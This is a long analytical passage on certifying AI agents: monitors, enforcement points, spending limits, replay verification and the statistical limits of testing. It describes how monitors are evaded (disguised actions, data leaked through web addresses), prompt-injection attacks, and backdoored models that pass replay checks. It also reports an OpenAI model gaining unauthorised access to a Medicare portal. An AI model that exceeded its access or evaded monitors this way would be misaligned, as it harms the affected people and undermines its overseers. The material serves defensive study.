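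Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that has to update a particular service and reaches it through an alias. A hidden setting can point the alias to a different service without changing any response the agent receives. The refund agent could face the same problem if it pays to "the saved card for order 1182". In one run, the payment company's reference leads to the customer's card, and in another, after a fault, it leads to a stranger's. Both logs show a successful $80 refund. Ten monitors reading the log could not tell the runs apart, but a record of which card received the money would distinguish them.

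The paper also gives an exact test for whether extra information is enough. A correct verdict is possible if and only if all runs with the same record and the same extra information require the same verdict. Payment records can pass this test for the claim that the money reached the customer's card, but they fail it for the claim that the customer deserved a refund, because the payment looks the same whether or not the goods arrived broken. To check that second claim, the assessor would need other evidence, such as an inspection of the returned goods.

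The logic of Proposition 1 is hard to dispute, so any disagreement will be about whether the two matching runs exist. Li and colleagues accept that someone has to establish this for each deployment, and that better instruments, a clearer goal or a more restricted environment can remove the ambiguity. They list settlement reconciliation, the kind of matching shown above, among the tasks where a machine can check each output. The retailer could therefore automate the comparison once the bank's data is available, and keep human reviewers for doubtful claims.

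A real log usually contains less than the full record in the proof, so even more pairs of runs will look identical to an assessor who reads only the log. Proposition 1 rules out only perfect certification. A monitor can still catch most errors at a known rate, but measuring that rate requires a set of cases for which someone already knows the right answer. The proposition therefore supports the claim that when the record leaves a question open, certifying the answer requires information from outside the record.

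### How far apart outside checks can be

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can certify in advance, for every system in a broad class, that it will keep its goal forever. They conclude that systems must be checked during operation, and they offer a formula for how many steps a system may take between checks.

Suppose that each step is correct with probability at least p, provided that all the steps before it were correct. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least p^L. If the operator wants this probability to be at least t, L must satisfy p^L ≥ t. Taking logarithms gives L ≤ ln t / ln p, where the inequality reverses because ln p is negative. The longest permitted stretch is the largest whole number that satisfies this:

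L* = floor(ln t / ln p)

With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the division gives 0.693 / 0.0513, or about 13.5, so L* is 13. The probability that all steps are correct is at least 0.513 for 13 steps, but this lower bound falls to 0.488 for 14. L* changes greatly with both p and t.

| Chance that each step is correct (p) | L* for t = 0.5 | L* for t = 0.9 | L* for t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
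| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |

A zero means that even a single step misses the target. The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The steps have a fixed size, and the operator has tested that p holds for every history the system might encounter.
- Each stretch starts from a correct state.
- A step counts as correct only if its irreversible consequences are acceptable too.
- The task succeeds if every step is correct.

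The steps do not have to be independent of each other, because p already takes the earlier steps into account.

The formula doesn't account for how good the outside checks are. Li and colleagues deal with that separately by assuming that a check never spoils correct work and fixes an error with probability at least q. For a task of 100 steps with p = 0.95, checks every 13 steps and q = 0.99, the chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is at most 3.83%. With a single check at the end, the chance that the work is still wrong afterwards is at most 0.99%. The larger figure includes errors that the system repairs later, and Li and colleagues warn that the two upper limits can't be used to judge which schedule works better. They also acknowledge that real reviewers sometimes miss errors and sometimes turn correct answers into wrong ones.

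The formula suits a coding agent better than the refund agent. A coding agent builds each change on the last, so one early mistake can ruin everything after it. A wrong refund usually doesn't make the next one wrong, and the retailer cares more about the number and size of the errors than about whether a batch is flawless. A check after the tenth refund also can't bring back money already paid out. Li and colleagues call for checks before irreversible actions, which for this agent would mean checking some refunds before payment.

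Estimating p is also difficult in practice, because someone has to know which past steps were correct, and that can require outside evidence. The retailer would therefore need a period of intensive checking before it could use the formula to justify checking less often.

### What late detection cost in the Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) attributes the date to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. OpenAI was using the experimental model internally to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model reached internal files, credentials and aggregate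 statistics, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patient records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model accesses the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the access | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports it to the national cyber security centre | 89 |

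OpenAI discovered the access only because a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face led it to review earlier training and evaluation work. It told the agency almost four weeks later. It sent the message to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The last date in the table comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and said it should have handled its response better.

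Weeks afterwards, OpenAI could still describe the model's task and the files it had reached, so some usable record must have survived. A reconstruction test on that record might have succeeded. But observability also means that people can see what a system does as it happens, and OpenAI failed to do this for about eight weeks. The government's systems did not detect the access either. Albanese said an investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

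The known harm was limited, but for 84 days OpenAI did not warn Services Australia to replace the credentials or look for further damage. A certificate covering only OpenAI's released products would not have applied to the model, because the access took place during internal training and evaluation.

An assessor should therefore measure the delay as well as the quality of the record. With the retailer's permission, the assessor could arrange a $1 refund that matches no order and time how long it takes someone to notice. The delay matters because a fault in the refund agent could cost up to $5,000 a day. A retailer that checks its log against the bank's list every morning will learn of a missing entry far sooner than one that waits for the annual audit.

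### Estimating the risk that observation misses

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, start from the view that an operator will never observe everything. They propose estimating how much risk the operator's view of a single action misses, and restricting the agent as that estimate grows. Their rule allows an action only if

S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε

where S is the observed capacity, meaning an estimate, based on past behaviour, of how likely the action is to fall within the agent's normal range. The small margin ε is there for safety. The other three terms make up the estimate of unobserved risk:

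- U, for uncertainty, measures drift. The software compares the agent's recent mix of payment outcomes and tool calls with a reference mix.
- SB, for structural bias, compares how often the controls block one group of customers with how often they block everyone else.
- RG, for reality gap, covers sequences that are harmless one action at a time, such as several payments that each stay just below an approval limit.

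The paper's software, RiskGate, runs separate checks instead of calculating this sum directly. Any check can block an action, and no later check can reverse a block. A Viability Index between −1 and +1 summarises how far the agent is from its limits on drift, bias and the stability of the software's own learning, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software fits a straight line to the last 50 values to predict when the index will reach zero. If the index falls below 0.3, an automatic controller tightens the agent's limits. The controller can also stop the agent, but it cannot loosen the limits, so an attacker cannot use it to loosen them.

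Marín and Chaudhary report no measured tests, leaving detection rates, false-alarm rates and comparisons with other tools to later work. They apply their equations to two invented cases. In one, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each below the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. The drift measure barely moves, but the sequence check blocks the fifth transfer. By then $19,200 has gone, even though the rule as they state it needs only three such transfers to trigger.

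The other case involves a credit agent that gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. The controller intervenes after 300 applications, 108 before a standard statistical test would have raised the alarm. It intervenes because the gap between the groups has passed a preset target, not because of the index, which is still at 0.76. The straight-line forecast predicts trouble only after another 1,219 applications, but without the intervention the agent would have crossed its fairness limit after 181. The forecast is wrong because the index averages one failing measure with two healthy ones. It errs in the unsafe direction by predicting the danger too late, though Marín and Chaudhary call it "conservative".

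They also compare RiskGate with 11 documented failures from another team's two-week exercise. They judge, without rerunning the failures to check, that it would offer high coverage of two, partial coverage of eight and low coverage of one.

This approach weakens one version of the necessity claim. If an operator can tighten an agent's limits whenever its behaviour becomes harder to predict, imperfect observation is not always a reason to refuse certification. The operator could restrict the agent to smaller payments until the evidence improves.

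Marín and Chaudhary's framework still needs a record, because all three of its risk terms depend on accumulated history. They argue that a system without this history in effect treats unobserved risk as zero. By "unobserved" they mainly mean risk that is invisible in a single action, which they look for in a longer record. They present continuous monitoring as necessary only within their framework, but that framework is also supposed to cope with limited observation.

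Proposition 1 also applies to this method. If a refund goes to a stranger's card and the record looks the same as for a correct refund, every term in the rule has the same value in both cases. RiskGate also learns which of its past decisions were right from fraud investigations and analysts' reviews, whose findings come from outside the agent's record. It could give the retailer a reason to lower the $200 limit when refunds start to look unusual, but if its data came from the retailer's log, its estimates would leave out the 22 refunds missing from that log.

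## Testing whether the system's actions are bounded

A perfect log of a wrong refund does not bring the money back, so the assessor also has to establish what the agent is able to do. The mechanism that limits this, called an enforcement point, stands between the agent's decisions and their effects. For the refund agent, this could be a payment server that the retailer runs separately. A refund would pass through it in six steps:

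1. The agent sends a request, such as "refund $80 to the card used for order 1182".
2. The server works out which agent is asking from the credential on the connection, not from a name in the message.
3. It checks that this agent may issue refunds, and refuses any type of action that nobody has defined.
4. It checks the details: the order exists, the card matches and the amount is no more than $200.
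5. It adds the amount to its running totals and checks those against their limits.
6. If every check passes, the server itself instructs the payment company.

Oswal and Cadeddu explain that ordinary network controls cannot bound an agent's actions, because permission to reach a payment service does not limit which payments the agent may make. Their control system also checks an off switch on every request, so an operator can stop an agent at its next action instead of waiting for its credential to expire.

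In Oswal and Cadeddu's example, the last step returns the decision to the agent, "which proceeds or does not". This step is easy to get wrong because a refund agent that held its own payment credentials could ignore a refusal, so the server has to hold them instead. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for coding agents. A monitor intercepts each request to the operating system before it is carried out, so a denied operation never takes effect, whatever the agent does.

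### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that one of them might write a hostile program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be impossible to tamper with, it must check every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson argued that if it is too large to test, nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

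Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the hardware didn't check every attempted access. The mechanism still failed the requirements if it included the operating system, whose 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

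The US government's catalogue of security controls still includes these requirements as a control, and CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the entry. None of the catalogue's standard baselines includes this control, so an organisation that follows only a baseline may not have a reference monitor.

For the refund agent, the requirements become questions that an assessor can test.

| Requirement | Question for the assessor | Example of a failure |
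|---|---|---|
| Every action goes through it | Can the agent reach the payment company by another route? | A script that the agent writes finds an old payment key in a shared folder |
| Nobody can tamper with it | Who can change the $200 limit? | The limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit |
| It is small enough to verify | Can the assessor read every rule and test both sides of every limit? | A language model decides which refunds look reasonable |

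Trying to break in is a poor way to answer these questions. Anderson pointed out that hired attackers can find a flaw, but their failure leaves the system's security unknown, because the result depends on how skilled they were. Fifty failed attempts are therefore weaker evidence than showing that the agent's computer has no other connection to the payment company.

That demonstration is difficult for an agent that can write and run code. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *Kairos* that a monitor attached to an agent's tools detects only the actions the agent declares, not what the agent's scripts do. They run the whole agent inside a small virtual machine, where tool calls, typed commands and scripts all leave as the same kinds of file and network operation. Their guarantee still assumes that nothing can leave the machine by another route and that the monitor and its host computer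 work correctly.

Language models make the third requirement harder to meet. *AgentBouncer* uses a language model, which nobody can test completely, to handle any request that its preset rules do not cover. Kairos also uses one by default, but only to decide cases that the rules leave open. The guarantee that nothing leaves without passing the monitor does not depend on the model's judgement. An assessor can certify that guarantee and measure the error rate of the model's decisions separately.

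### Whether training or monitoring can be a bound

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that neither training nor monitoring bounds an agent's actions. On this view, the retailer could not show that its agent is bounded by replying that the developer trained it not to overpay and that staff watch the payments. McCann works at Mashin, which has built a system of the kind the paper recommends.

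McCann distinguishes what a system can do from what its controls cover. In his example, an agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive data. The agent sends the data out by putting it into a web address and opening the page, which the filter doesn't check. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which the agent can't access, so that check covers something the agent can't do.

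The case against training is that it makes some actions unlikely but not impossible, so the chance of a violation grows with the number of actions. McCann adds an argument from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Compliance with the policy is such a property, so no test can correctly classify every program as compliant or non-compliant.

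Under McCann's alternative, programs can only describe actions in structured requests, and a separate component checks and performs them. The payment server can reject a $300 refund without predicting anything about the program that requested it.

Rice's theorem supports this design less strongly than McCann suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that refuses every program it cannot verify. A bound can accept such a checker, which would block some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. McCann concedes that approximate checks may err in only one direction, and that compliance can become decidable when programs use a restricted language. The objection to training doesn't depend on the theorem, because it is that training makes harmful actions unlikely rather than impossible.

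McCann's objection to monitoring is that a monitor detects only what the system exposes to it, and usually too late. He supposes that a monitor covers 99% of the ways in which a system can act. The chance that it misses at least one of n independent actions is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but an action that escapes the monitor is not necessarily harmful. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to escape, the chance that a harmful one escapes in 1,000 actions is about 1%. The independence assumption can also fail, making the risk lower or higher than calculated. No actions escape if the agent never uses the uncovered 1% of routes, but an attacker who knows about the gap will use it on the first attempt.

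McCann accepts that a monitor that can block actions before they take effect counts as a boundary, so this part of the argument is true partly by definition. An assessor can ignore what the retailer calls its tool and check whether the tool can stop a payment.

Sending every action through a boundary doesn't guarantee a correct decision there either. In the web-browsing example, the request to open a page would now reach the checker, but an address containing disguised customer data may look like any other address. To refuse it, the checker has to work out what the text means, which is the kind of judgement McCann wanted to avoid. He acknowledges that a system with a bad policy will enforce it faithfully.

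The argument still offers a useful distinction between two claims. Good test results can support the claim that an agent rarely overpays, because that claim is about its behaviour. But no amount of good behaviour can establish that the agent cannot pay more than $200 at a time, because that is a claim about the payment server.

### What the checker has to understand

In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) test how well different checkers work when an attacker disguises a forbidden action. They study robots that keep learning after deployment, and propose that a robot may gain skills freely but gain authority only when its operator signs for it. A monitor enforces this by judging each action by its effect rather than its name.

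The experiment used software rather than robots. The researchers ran 32 disguised attacks, covering four classes of effect, against four monitors. One type of attack refers to a forbidden target by another name.

| How the monitor judges an action | Attacks it allowed, out of 32 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| By the action's name | 24 | 75% |
| By searching for forbidden text | 16 | 50% |
| By examining file paths without running the action | 8 | 25% |
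| By tracing what the action touches as it runs | 0 | 0% |

The rates were the same in all four classes. Judging by name is common in current agent software, according to Qin and colleagues, so a buyer has more reason to worry about the 75% figure than to be reassured by the zero. The 32 attacks were not a random sample of those the system would meet, and one family of attacks had already defeated the simpler monitors before the researchers built the tracer. Even with a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of almost 9% at the 95% confidence level. The rates also count only attacks that got through, not legitimate actions that the monitors blocked.

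Qin and colleagues say their guarantee requires a sound checker for the actions the system can take, meaning one that never passes a forbidden effect as permitted. With such a checker, the boundary holds however bad the agent's judgement becomes. They report that sound checkers exist for restricted, structured sets of actions like the one they tested, but that building one for an unrestricted set is an unsolved problem. They built the systems they describe, and ask readers to weigh the examples accordingly.

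Agents that type commands into a computer terminal show why the condition matters. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for such agents, notes that earlier monitors assume structured requests with known meanings and explicit targets. A terminal command may have neither a known meaning nor an explicit target. Running the command to see what it does is unsafe, because it may change files or leak data before the monitor can react.

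The refund agent is much easier to check because a refund request has an order number, an amount and a card, and the server can interpret each of them. If the retailer also gave the agent a terminal, the server would still enforce its limits on refunds, but the assessor would have to find out what else the agent could reach through the terminal.

The researchers also tested whether training could replace the monitor. They taught three small language models a specific rule and tested them on new situations. The models became more cautious in general rather than learning the rule. In the most favourable case, the trained model broke the rule least often but also blocked the most legitimate actions, and overall it did no better than a model given a general prompt to be careful. Two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, already made reasonable choices, and the taught rule made no difference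 to them. This is some evidence that operators cannot rely on training to install their own limits, though it comes from only 14 scenarios.

### Operating conditions for vehicles and agents

Restricting an agent to actions that a checker can interpret is similar to how engineers limit self-driving vehicles. Engineers design a vehicle's driving system for certain conditions, such as particular types of road, a range of speeds, daylight or dry weather. These conditions are called the vehicle's operational design domain, and a safety claim about the vehicle applies only within them.

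An operational design domain mainly describes the conditions a system operates in, whereas a bound restricts what the system does. The refund agent needs both. Its domain might be orders from the retailer's own shop, less than 90 days old, paid in dollars, with customer emails in English. The payment server can enforce the limits on order age and currency because it can look both up, but it cannot easily tell whether the agent has understood an email in another language. An assessor should therefore separate the conditions a mechanism enforces from those the retailer has only written down.

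Changing conditions are also harder for vehicles to handle than for the payment server. A car that enters sudden fog on a motorway cannot simply stop acting while it is moving, so it needs a tested way to hand over control or reach a safe stop. The payment server can refuse a refund and leave the money where it is, which makes a rule of "refuse when in doubt" much safer for payments than for driving.

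### Why a limit on each refund is not enough

Suppose a customer who bought a $900 television sends five emails, each claiming $180 for a different fault. Every refund is below the $200 limit, so a server that checks only individual payments allows all five. If nothing links the refunds to the order, the customer can keep claiming refunds. The $5,000 daily limit stops the payments only after the 27th, when the customer has received $4,860.

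The server therefore needs several running totals. The retailer could choose limits such as these:

| Running total | Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds on one order | The price of the order | Splitting one claim into many |
| Refunds to one customer in 30 days | $400 | False claims on many orders |
| Refunds to one card in 30 days | $400 | Several accounts that share a card |
| All refunds in 24 hours | $5,000 | A sudden fault or a group of attackers |
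| All refunds in seven days | $10,000 | A steady loss that nobody notices |

The weekly limit cuts the largest possible loss in a year from about $1.8 million to about $530,000. The totals should cover the account rather than the agent, because otherwise a second agent using the same account would get a separate allowance.

Whether the limit holds also depends on how the server counts. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $5,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $5,000 at 12:10 a.m. A rolling total over the previous 24 hours prevents this. The agent can also exceed the limit when two requests arrive together. With $4,900 already spent, the server might check two $100 refunds at the same moment, approve each because it is within the limit on its own, and bring the total to $5,100.

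*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language and enforcement core that deduct each call from an agent's allowance before the tool runs and do not restore the amount if the tool fails. An agent therefore can't exceed its allowance by repeating a call whose outcome is unknown. But failed attempts also use up the allowance, so 25 failed refunds of $200 would exhaust the refund agent's daily limit without paying anyone. The formal proofs behind Agenra assume that calls arrive one at a time, so an assessor would still have to test simultaneous requests.

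Changing a limit can have unintended effects. In an example from the same paper, an agent may delete file B once and file A once, under two separate permissions. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, the agent can delete A twice, and if it deletes A first, it may have no permission left for B. The researchers built checks for such changes and tried them on 51 examples that they wrote themselves. The checks approved all 21 changes that kept every legitimate sequence of actions working and none of the 30 that broke one. A change can still be unsafe even if it keeps legitimate work possible, such as raising the number of reports an agent may send, which allows a second report to go out. An assessor should retest the totals whenever the retailer edits them.

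### Actions that nobody can undo

Limits restrict how much the agent can lose, but they don't recover money it has already paid. ICA's constraint that every action be reversible conflicts with its looser tool layer. Article V, one of ICA's 11 rules for running systems, is between the two in strictness. It allows an irreversible action if the action has an authorisation token and "a declared rollback path".

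Article V makes no sense if read literally, because an irreversible action can't be rolled back. It becomes coherent if "rollback" includes a later action that reduces the harm, such as sending a correction after a wrong email or asking a customer to return money. These actions are weaker than a reversal, because the recipient has still read the email and the customer may refuse.

Requiring true reversal would also exclude nearly all agents that email or pay other people, though it would suit agents that edit their operator's own files. Hempel and colleagues observe that an effect on an outside party is generally irreversible once it has left the system. Schreck probably did not intend this exclusion, because another ICA article sets conditions for financial transactions, which suggests that certified systems may make them. It is more reasonable to require that the operator can either reverse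 an action or keep its harm acceptable in some other way. There are three main ways to do this.

A monitor can delay an action until more evidence arrives. In Kairos, the monitor may release an action, refuse it or defer it. It applies deferred file changes to a copy that only the agent sees, and it holds some outgoing messages while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. In one example, a web page leads a coding agent to install a small program that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. The monitor cannot tell whether the program is harmless, so it holds the change. When the program runs and tries to send out a secret key, the monitor blocks the attempt and discards the program.

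On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's inputs, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without protection. Under a strict version that refused everything its rules could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security.

The retailer could hold every refund for 24 hours, since a customer can usually wait a day. Repeated claims for the same television would then show up before any money left. The delay helps only if a person or a program reviews the held refunds, and it doesn't work for requests that the agent needs answered before it can continue.

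A person can approve risky actions in advance. Agenra ties each approval to one exact call and cancels it after a single use, so an agent cannot get approval for one message and send an edited version. The software can confirm that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer judged well. Qin and colleagues warn that people start to approve requests out of habit when a system asks too often, and suggest lighter approval for routine requests. If a person had to approve every refund, the agent would also no longer make payments autonomously. The retailer could instead require approval only for refunds above $100, or for a customer's second claim in a month. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists approval gates for sensitive actions and dual control for high-risk ones.

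The retailer can accept that some wrong refunds are final and cap their total. A cap works for payments because the retailer can add up the losses and decide in advance how much it can afford to lose. A cap works badly for emails because a single message could reveal one customer's address to another, so the retailer would do better to limit each email's content and recipient. The mail server could take the recipient's address from the order record instead of from the agent, and send only approved templates unless a person has read the message.

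The rules of the certifier's scheme determine whether it should accept any of these in place of reversal. The assessor can still test them like the other limits, by trying to release a held refund early, reuse an old approval or exceed a total.

### What bounding costs

Every check adds a delay. Oswal and Cadeddu list three steps between the agent's decision and its action: a trip across the network, an evaluation of the rules and a write to permanent storage. The evaluation can be fast. Hempel and colleagues measured about 1.9 milliseconds for each file operation and 1.2 for each network request. McCann reports a median of 0.23 milliseconds with checks and 0.24 without, so any added delay was too small to detect in his 50 runs. These delays would not matter to a customer waiting for a refund.

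Keeping a signed record can slow the system down. If it must sign each entry before it handles the next, requests queue up, and the slowest ones are delayed most. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest answering first and signing shortly afterwards. They point out that this is a security decision, because each action then takes effect before its record is tamper-evident.

Their design also needs a helper program beside each agent to obtain and renew its credentials. They call this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. An agent with these controls required several times as much code as the same agent without them, although later agents can reuse most of it.

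The most serious drawback is that when the checking service fails, Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses every action, which stops every agent that depends on the service. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. For the retailer, this means late refunds and some annoyed customers. Letting payments through during an outage would be worse, because none of the limits would apply and a thief would have a reason to cause an outage.

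An assessor can test this by switching off the payment server, with the retailer's agreement, and having the agent request a $1 refund. If the money arrives, the agent has another route to the payment company. The assessor should then restart the server and check its running totals. If they have reset to zero, anyone who can crash the server can give the agent another $5,000 to spend.

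## Testing whether outsiders can verify the claims

An assessor who switches off the payment server and sees the $1 refund fail has good evidence that the limits hold. The retailer's bank, insurer and customers did not see the test and have only a certificate. They can ask whether the certificate is authentic, whether the assessment was sound, and whether the agent running today is the one the assessor examined. These questions need separate answers, because an authentic certificate can rest on a careless test, and the retailer may have replaced the agent since the test, however careful it was.

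### What ICA's digital signature proves

ICA issues each certificate as a digitally signed file. The issuer uses a private key to calculate a signature from the certificate's contents, and anyone with the published key can check that the contents still match the signature. If the retailer changed a refund limit on its certificate from $200 to $2,000, the check would fail.

Schreck explains that a successful check means the certificate is genuine and nobody has altered it since ICA signed it. The check does not protect against theft of the signing key, because a thief could issue valid certificates for agents that nobody had assessed. Schreck plans to make this harder by keeping the key in special hardware and requiring several parties to sign.

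The signature does not show that the assessment was sound. If the assessor wrote down the wrong limit, the signature would still be valid. To find the mistake, an outsider would need the assessment record, which contains the ratings, findings and evidence. ICA keeps that record private by default, although it gives the certified company a full copy and regulators can lawfully request one. It also withholds its detailed scoring method, because Schreck fears that developers would train their systems to pass the test. The worry is reasonable, but ICA could still let independent assessors rescore a sample of its past cases.

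The signature also cannot show whether the agent has changed since signing. Schreck criticises other schemes because outsiders cannot verify their certificates "against the current state of the certified system", but ICA's signature covers only the facts on the day of signing. ICA can revoke a certificate, but the signature on the old file would still pass the check. An outsider would have to consult a list of valid certificates and rely on whoever kept it up to date.

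A certificate would be more useful to outsiders if it stated what kind of evidence supported each claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) allows documentation alone to support only a Level 1 claim, and requires detailed evidence from inspections, evaluations or tests for anything higher. A written policy limiting refunds to $200 would therefore support a lower-level claim than a test in which the server rejected a request for $201. Parts of AIUC-1 would remain at Level 1 under this rule, because documentation alone can satisfy some of its controls on safety and society (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

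### How much a run of successful tests proves

Suppose that the refund agent mishandles a fraction p of its refunds. The chance that n independent, randomly chosen refunds are all correct is (1 − p)^n. If the assessor finds no errors, any value of p that would make this result very unlikely can be ruled out. Setting the chance equal to a small number a and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

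p ≤ 1 − a^(1/n)

The assessor can state this bound with confidence 1 − a. For 95% confidence, a is 0.05.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.092% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.00010% | 0.00015% |

If the agent passes every test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that the agent fails less than once in a million refunds would therefore take about three million tests. At 6,000 refunds a quarter, the retailer would need 125 years to collect that many real cases.

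A single wrong refund in 100 raises the upper bound from 3.0% to 4.7%. If the retailer fixes the fault and reruns the failed case, it still can't claim 100 successes, because the other 99 came from an earlier version of the agent.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that someone can tell whether each result is correct. AIUC-1 certification involves more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. If an agent passed 5,000 randomly chosen real cases, its failure rate would be below 0.06% at 95% confidence. But testers choose which attacks to simulate, and 1,000 versions of the same trick may reveal little more than the first ten, so the number of simulations doesn't by itself support any particular failure rate.

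### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may have to average less than one failure per billion hours (about 114,000 years). Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take more than 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or more than 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

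Developers could try to reduce the testing needed by building several versions of the software and testing each to a more modest standard. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, they should fail together only once in 100 million uses. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume this independence. Different programmers may make the same mistake, and checking that joint failures are that rare takes about as much testing as the multiple versions were supposed to avoid.

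Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After one year without a failure, the chance of another such year is therefore only 50%. For that chance to reach 99%, the system would have to run for 99 years without a failure.

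An observer with good reason to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but that reason must come from something other than the test results, such as the system's design or a proof about part of the system.

These results do not rule out certifying the refund agent, because its failure rate does not have to be as low as an aircraft's. If 3% of its 24,000 refunds a year were wrong and each cost the full $200, the retailer would lose $144,000 a year, and it can decide whether it can afford that. A run of 100 tests without an error is enough to support the claim that the error rate is at most 3%, at 95% confidence. A claim that the agent will never send a customer's address to a stranger needs a different kind of evidence.

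### Replaying an agent's work

Zhou applies the same bound to reruns of an agent's declared model on its recorded inputs. The verifier counts the characters that match at the same position in the new and original outputs, and divides that count by the length of the longer output. If the score reaches a set threshold, the rerun passes.

Suppose an attacker has secretly replaced the model and 100 randomly chosen replays all pass. At 99% confidence, the replacement's output differs from the original's on at most 4.5% of the inputs the agent receives in use. For the refund agent, that could still be 1,080 refunds a year, and the attacker can choose which ones. A model that misbehaves only when an email contains a secret phrase, present in one email in 10,000, has a 99% chance of passing all 100 replays.

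Replay also depends on the same model giving nearly the same answer twice. Zhou tested this with nine models from seven providers, using the setting that should make their outputs least random. The average scores varied widely.

| Model | Average match with its own repeated output |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
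| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Outputs from different models matched at 0.114 on average, so even Kimi K2.5's outputs resembled each other more than outputs from different models typically did. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which reason at length before answering, all scored low. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, but running 100 prompts ten times on nine models would require 9,000, so the description of the study is missing something.

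Averages don't show how often a single comparison gives the wrong answer. At the best threshold Zhou found for this score, the pass rate was 57 percentage points higher for genuine replays than for replays from a different model. The rates at which genuine replays fail and substitutes pass therefore add up to 43%. Even if every substitute failed, genuine models would fail 43% of the time. For agents that write prose, Zhou suggests a threshold of 0.10, which is lower than the average match between different models, so a substitute could often pass.

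This is a problem for the bound, which requires every replay to pass. An honest agent that passes 99% of its replays has only a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row, and one that passes 95% has less than a 1% chance. The verifier would have to allow some failures, which would loosen the bound.

In another experiment, Zhou trained hidden misbehaviour into three small open models and detected about 99% of the altered versions. These were easy to spot because training had changed their wording even on ordinary inputs. But a detection rate means little unless we also know how often the unaltered models fail the same checks, and Zhou does not settle whether a stealthier attack could escape detection.

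The verifier could avoid much of this difficulty by ignoring the refund agent's emails and comparing only the order number, amount and card in each refund request. When replayed, a faithful agent should choose the same refund even if it words the explanation differently. But replay would show only that the declared model made the decision, so an agent that consistently misreads orders would still pass.

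The verifier needs access to the same version of the model, which a provider may have withdrawn, and must be able to replay every earlier agent in the chain. If another company's agent summarises the customers' emails and nobody can check it, replaying the refund agent shows only that it handled the summaries faithfully. Rerunning every decision would roughly double the computing work, but rerunning a sample of 100 would add very little.

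### What a proof can establish in advance

A proof can cover every case, including ones no tester thought to try. But the theorem by Li and colleagues on certification in advance rules out a certifier that reads any system's description, always gives an answer, and is always right about the system's entire future.

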